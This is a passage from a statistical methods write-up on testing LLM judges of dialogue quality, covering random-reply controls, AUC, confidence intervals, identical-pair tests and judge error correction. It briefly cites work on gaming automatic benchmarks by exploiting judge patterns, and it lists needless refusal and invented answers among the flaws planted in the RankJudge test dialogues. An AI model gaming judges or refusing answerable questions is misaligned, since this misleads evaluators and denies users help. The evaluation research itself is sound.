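AUC = P(selected scores higher) + ½ × P(both score the same)

For the cross-dialogue arm, the calculation goes through the possible scores of a selected reply:

- A 5 beats every random reply, so it contributes 0.30 × 1 = 0.300.
- A 4 beats 95% of them and ties with 5%, so it contributes 0.50 × 0.975 = 0.488.
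- A 3 beats 85% and ties with 10%, so it contributes 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135.
- A 2 beats 60% and ties with 25%, so it contributes 0.05 × 0.725 = 0.036.

The sum is 0.96. The same calculation for the same-context arm gives 0.30 × 0.875 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.54. A value of 0.5 would mean no tendency either way.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't assume equal steps between them, but it also doesn't measure the size of each win. A 5 against a 1 counts as much as a 5 against a 4, and once the two sets of scores no longer overlap, AUC stays at 1 even if they move further apart. AUC also doesn't show how many pairs tie. In the same-context comparison, 36% of pairs tie, and leaving them out raises AUC from 0.54 to 0.56. For paired data, Peres relays the advice to report AUC both with and without ties.

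The two arms can have different scores and still give an AUC of 0.5, as *Longitudinal Extension of the Win Odds for Ordinal Repeated Measurements* notes for this statistic in general. For example, AUC would be exactly 0.5 if every selected reply scored 3, half the random replies scored 1 and the other half scored 5.

The calculation above compares replies across all conversations. Comparing replies only within the same conversation may give a different answer. In *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a judge scored correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. The AUC was 0.855 over all pairs but 0.735 within questions, because correct answers came mostly from easy questions, which were also easier for the judge to assess. A random-selection control with one selected and one random reply per conversation avoids this inflation, since every conversation contributes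 equally to both groups. Differences between conversations then act as noise and tend to pull the overall AUC towards 0.5, so the within-conversation AUC is again better to report.

### Why a small p-value proves little

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the judge really scored both arms alike. It depends on the number of conversations as well as the size of the gap. In an example from Peres, two groups differ by 0.3 mmol/L in blood sugar. The p-value is 0.278 with 10 people per group and 0.014 with 50, although the means and standard deviation are the same.

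Random replies from other dialogues are so much worse than real ones that nearly any judge will produce a statistically significant difference. For example, a judge could give nine out of ten random replies the same score as the selected reply, and give the tenth three points less. The mean difference would be 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.9. With 200 conversations, the p-value would be below 0.0001, even though the judge missed 90% of the irrelevant replies. The within-conversation AUC of only 0.55 would make this failure obvious.

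Significance can also mislead when the true gap is small or zero, because with enough conversations, even a judge's slight bias towards one arm becomes significant. Arawjo (2026) simulated biased judges in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and found that this can happen even when judges agree closely with people. On five-point scales, the false-positive rate was highest when common agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect".

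### Why 0.54 is ambiguous

The same-context scores would match the selected scores if 5% of replies moved from 3 to 4 and another 5% moved from 4 to 5. At least two very different situations could produce this difference.

Two different situations can produce the same small gap between selected and random responses. The candidates may be nearly all alike, so that the selected reply is truly one point better in only 10% of conversations, and an excellent judge scores it one point higher each time. Or the selected reply may be one point better in every conversation, but the judge scores it higher in only one out of ten. Both situations give the same distribution of scores, with a mean difference of 0.10 and an AUC of 0.54. Scoring more conversations would make these figures more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is correct. That requires evidence about the replies themselves, such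 as human ratings or candidates with a known flaw.

### Designing the comparison

The judge should score every arm with the same prompt, model version and settings, and the prompt should not reveal which arm a response came from. Mixing responses from all arms in random order also protects the comparison from changes in a commercial model during the run.

Many judges give longer replies higher scores, so the comparison needs to account for length. Arawjo simulates a student who tests whether a set of style rules improves written feedback. The rules improve the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shorten it. Because the judge gives longer feedback higher scores, the measured difference is −0.08, even though the judge's agreement with the student's own ratings is 0.83. Shuffling already equalises length in a cross-dialogue arm. In a same-context arm, the researcher can draw the random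 candidate from those similar in length to the selected one. Matching on length may remove part of a real improvement if the selector picks longer replies because they are more complete, so it's best to report the gap with and without matching.

Averaging several random draws per conversation gives a more precise estimate than using one. In the cross-dialogue example, averaging five independent draws shrinks the standard error by about a quarter, as much as adding 74% more conversations would. In a same-context arm with few candidates, the judge can score them all. Their average is the expected score of a random pick, so random selection adds no variance to the estimate.

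Extra draws don't count as extra conversations, though. With 200 conversations and five draws each, the correct standard error in the example is about 0.063. Treating the 1,000 differences as independent gives 0.037, which is 41% too small. An underestimate of this size is realistic, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

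Several turns from one conversation cause the same problem, since they share a topic, a user and often an earlier mistake. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the correction as a sliding scale, from counting a whole group as one observation when its scores are perfectly correlated to counting each score separately when they are uncorrelated. With six turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.3 between their scores, 1,200 turns carry about as much information as 480 independent ones.

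A common remedy is to resample whole dialogues, which the library *evalci* (2026) does for any grouped data. From 200 dialogues, a program draws 200 with replacement, keeps all the turns and random replies that belong to each, and recomputes the gap. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Arawjo advises against this procedure, called the bootstrap, below 100 items, where most versions give intervals that are too narrow. In one demonstration with 20 items, 95% intervals contained the true difference only 88% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual normal approximation is also unreliable for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, including grouped ones.

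### How many dialogues, and how large a gap

The interval for a mean difference is roughly

gap ± 1.96 × s / √n

where n is the number of dialogues and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The shares of scores don't determine s, because they don't show which scores belong to the same dialogue. The table below assumes one random reply per dialogue, no correlation between the two scores in the cross-dialogue arm (s = 1.18), and a correlation of 0.5 in the same-context arm (s = 0.80), where easy conversations raise both scores.

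| Dialogues | Cross-dialogue gap of 2.45 | Same-context gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.12 to 2.78 | −0.12 to 0.32 |
| 200 | 2.29 to 2.61 | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| 800 | 2.37 to 2.53 | 0.04 to 0.16 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many dialogues. Fifty dialogues are plenty to establish the cross-dialogue gap, but the same-context gap would take about 500 for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

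The researcher should set the required gap before seeing the scores, or any positive result may count as a pass. For a cross-dialogue arm, a reasonable rule might be that the whole interval must lie above 2 points and the within-dialogue AUC must be at least 0.9. For a same-context arm, the researcher can name the smallest difference that would matter in practice, say 0.2 points. With 800 dialogues, the interval from 0.04 to 0.16 excludes zero but lies entirely below 0.2, so the gap is statistically significant but too small to matter. With 50 dialogues, the data can't rule out either a useful gap or no gap.

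*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* follows this approach. It fixes its bounds in advance and adds a null test on two samples from the same model.

### Correcting a pass rate for judge errors

Many evaluations report the share of replies that a judge accepts. If people have labelled some replies, the researcher can estimate how often the judge errs and correct this share. Sensitivity is the proportion of good replies that the judge accepts, and specificity is the proportion of bad replies that it rejects. The observed pass rate mixes correctly accepted good replies with wrongly accepted bad ones:

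observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the values in the simulations, and accepts 600 of 1,000 replies. The corrected pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.50. With 500 good replies and 500 bad ones, the judge would accept 450 of the good and 150 of the bad, which adds up to the 600 accepted.

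The interval also has to include the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If those rates are estimated from 100 good and 100 bad labelled replies, the interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. An interval based only on the 1,000 verdicts would run from 0.57 to 0.63 and miss the true value. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to detect similar comments in peer reviews, accounts for both sources of uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples whole papers and redraws the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each round.

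### Error rates from random replies are the wrong ones

Estimating specificity from the random arm, where nearly all replies are bad, can make the corrected rate less accurate than the uncorrected one. In the invented example, 5% of cross-dialogue replies score 4 or more, so if a 4 counts as a pass, the estimated specificity is 0.95. Using this in the formula instead of 0.7 gives (0.6 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.65, which is further from the true rate of 0.50 than the uncorrected rate of 0.60.

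Lee and colleagues show that the method works even if the share of good replies differs between the labelled set and the test set, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Random replies violate that condition because they are much easier to reject than a system's own bad replies. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes the bad replies of a deployed food-ordering agent. Human reviewers found 30 recurring problems, half of which concerned the contents of the cart, confirmations, recovery from errors or safety. The agent might add an item nobody had ordered, or lose track of which order the customer was confirming. These replies are on topic, and a judge has to compare several turns to see what is wrong.

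Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. Studies make a diagnostic test look better than it is when they compare very healthy people with very ill patients, whom *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls "the sickest of the sick". *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect by removing borderline blood samples from a population study. This raised the sensitivity of one antibody test from 85.3% to 95.9%, and that of another from 89.2% to 98.2%.

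Even a judge's error rates measured on real replies may not transfer from one system to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where the first was in fact more accurate by 0.048. The judge's raw verdicts scored the first model 0.127 lower than the second. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 0.330, with an interval that excluded zero. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so when a judge is barely better than chance, small errors in the estimated rates become large errors in the result. This divisor was only 0.09 for the first model's answers.

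It is safer to have people label a random sample of the replies under study, from every arm. For scores from 1 to 5, the simplest version of prediction-powered inference takes the gap people find in the labelled dialogues, subtracts the gap the judge finds in them, and adds the difference to the judge's overall gap. Suppose the judge finds a same-context gap of 0.10 over 800 dialogues. In a random 60 of them, people find a gap of 0.40 and the judge finds 0.12. The corrected gap is 0.10 + (0.40 − 0.12) = 0.38, which would suggest that the judge's gap is small because the judge is weak, not because the candidates are similar. Arawjo recommends labelling at least 30 items per arm and, for paired designs, labelling the same items in every arm.

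## Experiments with random, constant and identical responses

Dialogue evaluation used random replies before language models became judges. RUBER (2018) and many later metrics contain a small neural network that scores how well a reply suits the conversation. Training the network requires both good and bad replies, and the easiest way to get bad ones is to draw them at random from other conversations. The network learns to tell these from the real next lines, which are labelled as good. *PAIREVAL* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes USR, a 2020 metric that works this way.

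A network can do well at this task just by checking whether the reply and the conversation share a topic, the same shortcut that lets a judge pass a cross-dialogue control. The dataset DailyDialog++ (2020) therefore includes harder bad replies, which people wrote to look relevant without working as the next line. In an example from Park and colleagues, one friend hasn't seen the latest episode of a favourite show, and the other says they need to talk about it afterwards. The random reply is "Could you help me to translate this sentence?" The hand-written one, "Let's talk about it after you get on the new gardening tips," fits the conversation until its last few words.

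Park and colleagues trained a language model with seven billion parameters on both kinds of bad reply. On one set of DailyDialog replies, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with human ratings, compared with 0.52 for USR. On FED, a set of conversations from outside the training data, the correlations were 0.50 for the model and 0.12 for USR. The model is also much larger than USR, so these comparisons don't show how much of the difference came from training on the harder replies.

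### Corrupted replies

A more direct test gives a finished scorer replies with a known defect. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, made about 20 defective replies for each of 160 conversations. Of these, 100 came from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday small talk, and 60 from Topical-Chat, where speakers work supplied facts into longer replies. In one DailyDialog conversation, two thirsty people decide to get a drink and one asks what the other wants. The human reply is "I was thinking about getting a soda." A program corrupts it in four ways:

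- Speaker tags put a label such as "teacher:" or "user:" in front of the human reply.
- Static replies replace it with a fixed phrase, such as "Hello", "I don't know" or the unfinished "I will do".
- Ungrammatical replies damage it, for example by reversing the words or keeping only the nouns.
- Context repetitions copy the previous line, put that line in front of the human reply or, in Topical-Chat, copy one of the supplied facts.

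The scorers were UniEval, a trained metric with about 800 million parameters, and prompted judges based on Llama 2, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each judge gave a direct score (the number it wrote) and a probability-weighted score. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the corrupted reply fooled the scorer, apparently including ties, with DailyDialog first and Topical-Chat second.

| Scorer | Speaker tags | Static replies | Ungrammatical | Repeated context |
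|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 7% / 0% | 6% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 76% / 4% |
| Llama 2, direct | 32% / 5% | 10% / 14% | 11% / 3% | 40% / 20% |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 11% / 5% | 4% / 9% | 6% / 1% | 48% / 40% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 27% / 1% | 2% / 1% | 5% / 0% | 6% / 2% |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 3% / 0% | 3% / 1% | 1% / 0% | 5% / 4% |

Static replies are the closest of the four to a random arm, and all the scorers rejected most of them. Accepting some of the others may not have been an error. One of the fixed phrases is "I don't know, what do you think?", which is a sensible answer to the question about drinks. The program inserted it into every conversation, and nobody checked whether it was a bad reply in each one.

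Replies that repeated the context were much harder to detect. UniEval often gave high scores to exact copies of an earlier line. Vasselli and colleagues had expected this because of random negatives. A copied line is always on topic, so a metric trained on off-topic bad replies may score it as relevant. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, also failed on nearly half of these replies in DailyDialog. It rejected 96% of the static replies, so a test with only irrelevant lines would have missed the problem.

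UniEval did far better on Topical-Chat. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that longer replies make copying easier to detect. Human replies average 23 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Topical-Chat and 8 in DailyDialog. But UniEval was also trained on data from Topical-Chat, which may have helped.

The speaker-tag results depend heavily on how ties are counted. GPT-4o's direct scores agreed slightly better with human ratings on DailyDialog than its weighted scores did (a rank correlation of 0.56 against 0.53), but they failed the speaker-tag test nine times as often. Vasselli and colleagues attribute this to frequent ties. Giving a reply about soda the same whole number with and without "user:" in front is defensible if the rubric is about content, but it is a fault if a program uses the scores to choose which reply to send.

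Nobody designed these replies for a particular judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a system with no real ability can reach a high win rate on automatic benchmarks by exploiting patterns in how judges decide.

### Published random-selection arms

Dialogue studies that report a language-model judge's scores for a random condition are hard to find, and the few examples here randomise quite different things.

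In the murder-mystery experiment, Nonomura and Mori report the distribution of the GPT-4 judge's scores rather than their means. Conversations with a random speaking order most often got a 4 out of 5 on each of coherence, cooperativeness and diversity, while the full system got mostly 4s and 5s. The random arm is useful here because it shows that a 4 is less impressive than it sounds, although we learn little about the judge from it.

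*From Intents to Conversations* (2024) had GPT-4 rate synthetic customer conversations from 1 to 10 for fluency, flow of topics and coherence of the questions. For the random control, a program picked the customer's intents and questions at random but kept the usual distribution of conversation lengths, so length could not explain a low score. The study also had GPT-4 rate real customer chats, which gives the scale a reference point near the top and one near the bottom.

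In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) checked human raters with a similar pair of reference points. Professional scriptwriters wrote the dialogues, and five annotators compared each candidate reply with the writer's own next line. The candidates included a random reply and GPT-4o's rewording of the writer's line. As expected, the annotators gave the random reply the lowest marks and the reworded line the highest.

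The reworded line was almost certain to get high marks, because two of the three questions were about how similar the candidate was to the original in content and style. Only the third was about whether it was a reasonable next line. The low marks for the random reply are better evidence that the annotators were paying attention, but this evidence doesn't apply to language models. Subasic and colleagues found that, on the same dialogues, judges without a reference did not reliably predict the human ratings.

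The fullest set of scores comes from *Cognibit* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study that randomised people rather than replies. Cognibit is a social app in which language-model "twins" hold conversations for their users to find compatible people. The study compared three ways of picking five matches from 200 profiles for each of 30 users. A Llama 3.1 judge rated the matches from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had picked them.

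| How the program picks the matches | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.21 | 0.40 |
| By a formula based on the profiles | 2.82 | 0.70 |
| By the formula plus simulated conversations | 3.08 | 0.76 |

The formula scores much higher than random matches, with a Cohen's d of about 1.1, while the full system scores higher than the formula by a d of about 0.36. With 30 users, the second difference would be statistically significant only if users' scores under the two methods had a correlation above roughly 0.5. So the judge clearly scores random matches lower, but this doesn't settle whether the simulated conversations, the distinctive and expensive part of the system, improve anything.

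### Identical responses

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and report a difference where there is none. The cleanest test is to show it the same text twice. Zheng and colleagues used identical answers as a calibration check in their 2023 MT-Bench study. Usami, Hara and colleagues turned the check into a full experiment in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026). When two texts are identical, they call any verdict other than a tie "dark current", after the small current a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

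In a first, exploratory round, three open judges compared pairs of answers and could declare a tie. Each judge declared a tie in all 40 of its comparisons of identical ordinary text. But when both answers were empty or contained only spaces, Llama-3.1-8B named a winner all 80 times. Its pooled error rate of 67% over 120 comparisons is misleading, because every error occurred on blank input. The 80 errors also amount to little more than two observations, because each of the two blank conditions repeated a single prompt at temperature 0.

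A template error that drops both replies would give the judge blank input in a real dialogue evaluation. A judge like this one would then return a normal-looking verdict instead of a tie.

The same round also tested the judges on ten tasks, each with five requirements and answers that met anywhere from none to all five. When two answers differed by one requirement, Llama-3.1-8B chose the better one in 61% of comparisons, Qwen2.5-32B in 94% and Qwen2.5-14B in all of them. When they differed by five, all three judges chose the better one every time. A test that used only five-requirement differences would therefore have shown no difference between the judges, and a control that uses random responses from other dialogues is roughly such a test.

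Usami and colleagues also tested pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. Llama-3.1-8B, which had declared a tie on every pair of identical ordinary texts, named a winner in every comparison. Qwen2.5-14B did so in 99% of them and Qwen2.5-32B in 26%. Some of these choices could reflect real differences in quality that the checklist doesn't cover. That is unlikely for Llama, because in 58 of 60 pairs it chose by position, picking the other answer when the order was swapped. Identical pairs are therefore also an easy test, since a judge can pass it and still favor one of two equally good answers when their wording differs.

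A stricter prompt stopped Qwen2.5-32B from picking winners in these equal pairs. But when the responses differed by one requirement, it also cut the judge's success rate from 94% to 50%, because the judge declared ties instead of choosing the better response.

In the main study, Usami and colleagues tested this trade-off on 102 new questions from RewardBench 2, a public collection of questions with better and worse answers. The judge compared the better answer with an exact copy and with a worse answer of similar length. The researchers either asked the judge which answer was better (the neutral prompt) or told it to name a winner only if one answer had a material advantage (the strict prompt). They decided beforehand that the lower 95% confidence bound on a judge's rate of choosing the better answer had to be at least 75%.

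| Judge | Prompt | Winner named for identical texts | Better answer chosen | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% |

The results for identical texts are the same in every row, although the judges differ widely in their ability to find the better answer. This is expected, because a judge can pass this test by always declaring a tie. Both strict prompts missed the threshold, but Qwen3.6-35B missed it by only half a percentage point, which does not make it useless. With zero cases out of 102, the upper bound on the rate is 2.9%, so the true rate may not be zero.

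Whether the strict prompt made Qwen2.5-32B worse depends on how harmful a tie is compared with a wrong choice. In 204 comparisons with a worse answer, the neutral prompt led to 35 wrong choices and one tie, while the strict prompt led to 16 wrong choices, 67 ties and one unreadable output. If we count the unreadable output as a wrong choice, the strict prompt does less harm only when a tie is less than about 27% as harmful as a wrong choice. A program that has to send one of two replies and breaks ties at random will send the worse one in half of the ties, so each tie counts as half a wrong choice and the neutral prompt is better. For a researcher who can pass ties to human raters, the strict prompt might be worth using. With Qwen3.6-35B, the strict prompt increased both ties and wrong choices, so the neutral prompt is better in either case.

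The strict prompt did not cause a failure in two other judges given the same questions. With it, Qwen3.8 chose the better answer in 90% of comparisons and gpt-oss-120b in 87%. The only combination to miss a threshold was gpt-oss-120b with the neutral prompt. It chose the better answer 89% of the time but named a winner for two of the 102 identical pairs, which put the upper bound on that error rate at 6.0%, above the study's limit of 5%. Two verdicts are too few to show that this judge has a real problem. Still, the results show that a judge can pass either test while failing the other, and that a result for one judge and prompt is weak evidence about another.

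Usami and colleagues also tested pairs that were equally good but not identical, using computer code, where a program can check equality. Each of 96 tasks had a reference solution, a differently written solution that gave the same output for every permitted input, and a faulty one. Three judges declared a tie on every equivalent pair in both orders, and all three passed the 75% threshold for preferring the reference to the faulty solution. Judges in the early round had done much worse on equal answers in different words. But the code study used other judges, and its prompts told them to ignore style, length and efficiency, so it's unclear which change helped. Two replies in a conversation can rarely be shown to be equal by a test as precise as matching output.

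A judge that passes both tests overall may still be weak on one type of question. On 485 further questions, Qwen3.5-35B named no winner for any pair of identical answers, and it chose the better answer in 86% of comparisons with the neutral prompt and 80% with the strict one. On the subset about following precise instructions, it chose the better answer in 38% of comparisons with the strict prompt. The other 62% includes ties as well as wrong choices. A researcher whose rubric is mostly about following instructions should not rely on the overall figure.

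None of this material is dialogue, and the design suits pairwise comparison. A pointwise judge scores each copy in a separate call, so the identical-pair test would check whether it gives the same text the same score twice.

### Four architectures with almost the same score

Researchers may also get a near-tie without planning one. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues compared four designs for Cognibit's twins: a rule-based baseline, one with a simulated attention system, one with simulated emotions, and a hybrid of the last two. Three judges from the Qwen family rated 40 conversations per design on a scale of 1 to 10.

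| Design | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 8.56 | 8.19 | 8.00 |
| Attention | 8.54 | 8.22 | 7.95 |
| Emotions | 8.41 | 8.03 | 7.88 |
| Hybrid | 8.44 | 8.07 | 8.00 |
| Largest gap | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the designs do not differ in the surface quality of their conversations. They point out that the largest gap, 0.19, is smaller than the within-design standard deviations reported alongside it (0.29 to 0.58). But a gap between averages should be compared with the standard error of the difference, which is only about 0.06 to 0.13 with 40 conversations per design. The gap is therefore between 1.5 and 3 standard errors. Because it is the largest of 18 such gaps, it could still be due to chance. All three judges also rated the version with simulated emotions lowest, but they rated the same conversations, so their results aren't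 independent. The table supports the weaker conclusion that any differences the judges detect are too small to matter much on a ten-point scale.

Two findings suggest that the judges had at least some ability to tell good conversations from bad. They agreed moderately on which individual conversations were better, with rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.58, so their scores were not just noise. In another experiment, the Qwen2.5-7B judge gave prewritten template replies an average of 4.1 and replies from a language model about 8. But neither finding shows that these judges would detect an improvement much subtler than that four-point gap. The experiment also didn't measure whether the designs are better at estimating compatibility, which is what the twins are for.

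The first version of the paper reported much clearer differences, with scores of 8.2 for the hybrid, 7.9 for the rule-based design, 7.5 for the one with emotions and 7.2 for the one with attention. It attributed these scores to Qwen2.5-7B. Ye and colleagues later retracted these scores because they came from a simple program that scored length and keywords. They also withdrew a claim that a larger judge ranked the designs differently, because real judges did not reproduce that result.

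A scorer based on length and keywords would pass the identical-pair test perfectly, because two copies of a text have the same length and keywords. A shuffled control would expose this scorer if it looked only at the replies.

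## Experiments with smaller differences in quality

Random, constant and blank replies are all far worse than what a working system produces. Two versions of the same system usually differ much less in quality, and several 2026 studies test whether judges that can detect large differences can also detect smaller ones.

### Conversations between strangers

CANDOR is a collection of 1,656 recorded conversations between strangers, who talked for at least 25 minutes and then answered a long survey about how it had gone. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) turned the survey answers into a success score from 0 to 1 for the 1,636 conversations that had the necessary answers. The score reflects how the participants themselves felt about the conversation. By this measure, 91 conversations were highly successful, 35 were unsuccessful and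 1,510 were in between.

Four language models judged the conversations, three from either the recording or the transcript and one from transcripts only. In the pointwise format, they scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the higher score in a pair counted as the judge's choice. One test used all 3,185 pairs of a high-success and a low-success conversation. The other used 1,000 pairs from the whole collection whose success scores differed by more than 0.1. The table shows the pointwise results.

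| Judge | Rank correlation with participants | High against low | General pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal, audio | 0.32 | 93.6% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, text | 0.28 | 90.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, text | 0.24 | 94.3% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, audio | 0.20 | 86.6% | 62.1% |
| Rule: pick the longer transcript | – | 83.2% | 61.3% |

Phi-4, whose scores correlated best with the participants' ratings, ordered 93.6% of the extreme pairs correctly. On general pairs, every judge stayed below 70%, and the best beat the length rule by only five points. Length may be a sign of a successful conversation here, since strangers who enjoy talking have a reason to continue past the required 25 minutes. But a judge's accuracy shows that it understood the conversation only if it is higher than the length rule's.

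The success scores of the conversations in a general pair weren't very close. They differed by at least about one standard deviation, which was 0.094 in a reference set of 32 conversations that Züfle and colleagues chose to represent the whole collection.

A weak correlation can produce both results. If scores and ratings followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.32, a judge would correctly order about 85% of the extreme pairs and about two thirds of the pairs at least one standard deviation apart. Phi-4 does somewhat better than this on the extreme pairs and almost exactly matches it on the general pairs.

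The 93.6% is also less precise than 3,185 pairs would suggest, because the pairs come from only 126 conversations. Overrating one unsuccessful conversation can affect 91 pairs, nearly 3% of the total. The table also gives each judge's result with its best prompt, which raises all the scores slightly. However, some of the shortfall may be due to the participants' ratings, which depend on moods and first impressions that no recording fully captures, and the study has no figure for how well a person would do on the general pairs.

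Showing a judge both conversations at once did not help much. Qwen3.5-27B judged 91.0% of the extreme pairs and 64.8% of the general ones correctly. Phi-4 fell to 50% on both because it nearly always picked whichever conversation came first.

### Voice agents on the same task

For their second dataset, Züfle and colleagues do have a human benchmark. The Voice Arena Goal Dataset contains 200 voice conversations in which a caller books a flight for two people or reschedules one passenger. Each of the 40 tasks appears five times, once with a human agent and once with each of four commercial voice systems. An average of four people per task compared the five conversations two at a time and decided which agent handled the task better and which sounded more human. This gave 260 pairs without ties for task handling and 299 for humanness.

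| | Task handling | Humanness |
|---|---|---|
| One rater against the others | 84.2% | 86.7% |
| Rule: pick the shorter conversation | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| Best judge | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| Worst judge | 38.4% | 37.9% |

No judge beat the duration rule on task handling, and only one did on humanness. People agreed with one another far more often than the judges agreed with them, so noisy labels can't explain the judges' poor results. Phi-4, again judging from audio, was at chance on task handling (49.5%), although it had ordered nearly all of the extreme CANDOR pairs correctly.

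Longer conversations were better in CANDOR, but shorter ones were better here, so a judge that simply favoured long conversations would score well on CANDOR and below chance on flight bookings. Qwen3-Omni's 38.4% fits that pattern, though accuracy alone can't show that it relied on length. All four judges are small models by 2026 standards, so these results don't show the limit of what the strongest models can do.

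Züfle and colleagues also propose a way to make scores from different judges comparable. A researcher runs a new judge on the 32 reference conversations and rescales its scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the human ratings. Rescaling doesn't change the order of a judge's scores, so it can't help the judge tell two similar conversations apart.

### Easy pairs in the test set

Including easy pairs in a test set can make the same judge look much better. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge agreed with the reference labels on 98.2% of pairs that contained the deliberately unhelpful reply and on 67.6% of pairs of ordinary replies. Both figures exclude ties, which made up two thirds of the ordinary pairs. Counting each tie as half right lowers the 67.6% to 55.2%. When Landesberg added the unhelpful replies to the test set, the same judge's overall correlation with the reference labels rose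 from 0.47 to 0.82.

Part of the difficulty came from scoring each reply separately. When the same judge compared two replies directly, it declared a tie in only 4% of pairs. It was right in 78.5% of the pairs that its separate scores had left tied. Its accuracy still rose with the size of the difference, from 66% for the smallest gaps to 94% for the largest.

The choice of judge mattered too. Close cases are hard for judges, but a strong judge can still be useful for them. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice, and Llama-3.3-70B achieved 19%.

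### One flaw in one turn

Real replies rarely come with a known difference in quality, so Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, built the differences themselves. In each of their conversations, a user asks an assistant about a machine-learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations in pairs, and in one of each pair the assistant makes a single mistake in a single turn. There are seven kinds of mistake:

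- contradicting an earlier answer
- avoiding the question
- burying the answer in a muddled explanation
- inventing an answer that the document does not contain
- forgetting an instruction from earlier in the conversation
- guessing what an ambiguous question means
- refusing a question that the document answers

If the two conversations were identical apart from the mistake, a judge could find the mistake by looking for the only difference. GPT-5.5 therefore wrote them separately, but gave both assistants the same opportunity to make the mistake. When one assistant invents an answer to a question the document doesn't cover, the other also gets such a question and admits that it doesn't know.

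A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the turn with the mistake and the kind of mistake. Automatic checks kept 821 of 1,200 pairs. The researchers then dropped 118 pairs that all 21 judges got right or all got wrong, because those pairs don't show which judge is better. Most pairs in a cross-dialogue random control would probably also give every judge the same result.

RankJudge rates judges on the Elo scale, best known from chess, and treats each pair of conversations as an opponent. A pair gains rating points when judges fail on it. With J as the judge's rating and Q as the pair's, the chance that the judge succeeds is

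1 / (1 + 10^((Q − J) / 400))

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, at 1,959, and gpt-oss-20b had the lowest, at 762. Invented answers and needless refusals were the easiest mistakes to find, with a median rating of 849. Guessing at an ambiguous question was the hardest, at 1,525. Putting these ratings into the formula gives the following chances of success on a typical pair.

| Judge | Invented answer or needless refusal | Guess at an ambiguous question |
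|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.8% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38% | 1% |

A test made only of invented answers would show little difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, but on ambiguous questions one is reliable and the other usually fails. This is because a judge can check an invented fact against the document, but to detect a missing request for clarification it has to identify another possible meaning of the user's question.

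These percentages come from a strict criterion, which a judge can fail by naming the wrong mistake even if it prefers the right conversation. Ignoring the kind of mistake hardly changed the ranking of the judges. For 100 of the pairs, the judges also scored each conversation separately, on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the flawless conversation over four points higher than the other one, while the three weakest judges scored it less than one point higher.

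The constructed labels are mostly correct. The researchers read 120 of the pairs and found 17 with wrong or debatable labels. Most of these were among the hardest pairs, so the researchers removed the hardest 5%. Using GPT-5.5 to write the conversations affected its own rank as a judge. It ranked second on the conversations it wrote and seventh on a smaller set written by Claude Opus 4.7. The order of the judges that wrote neither set was almost the same on both.

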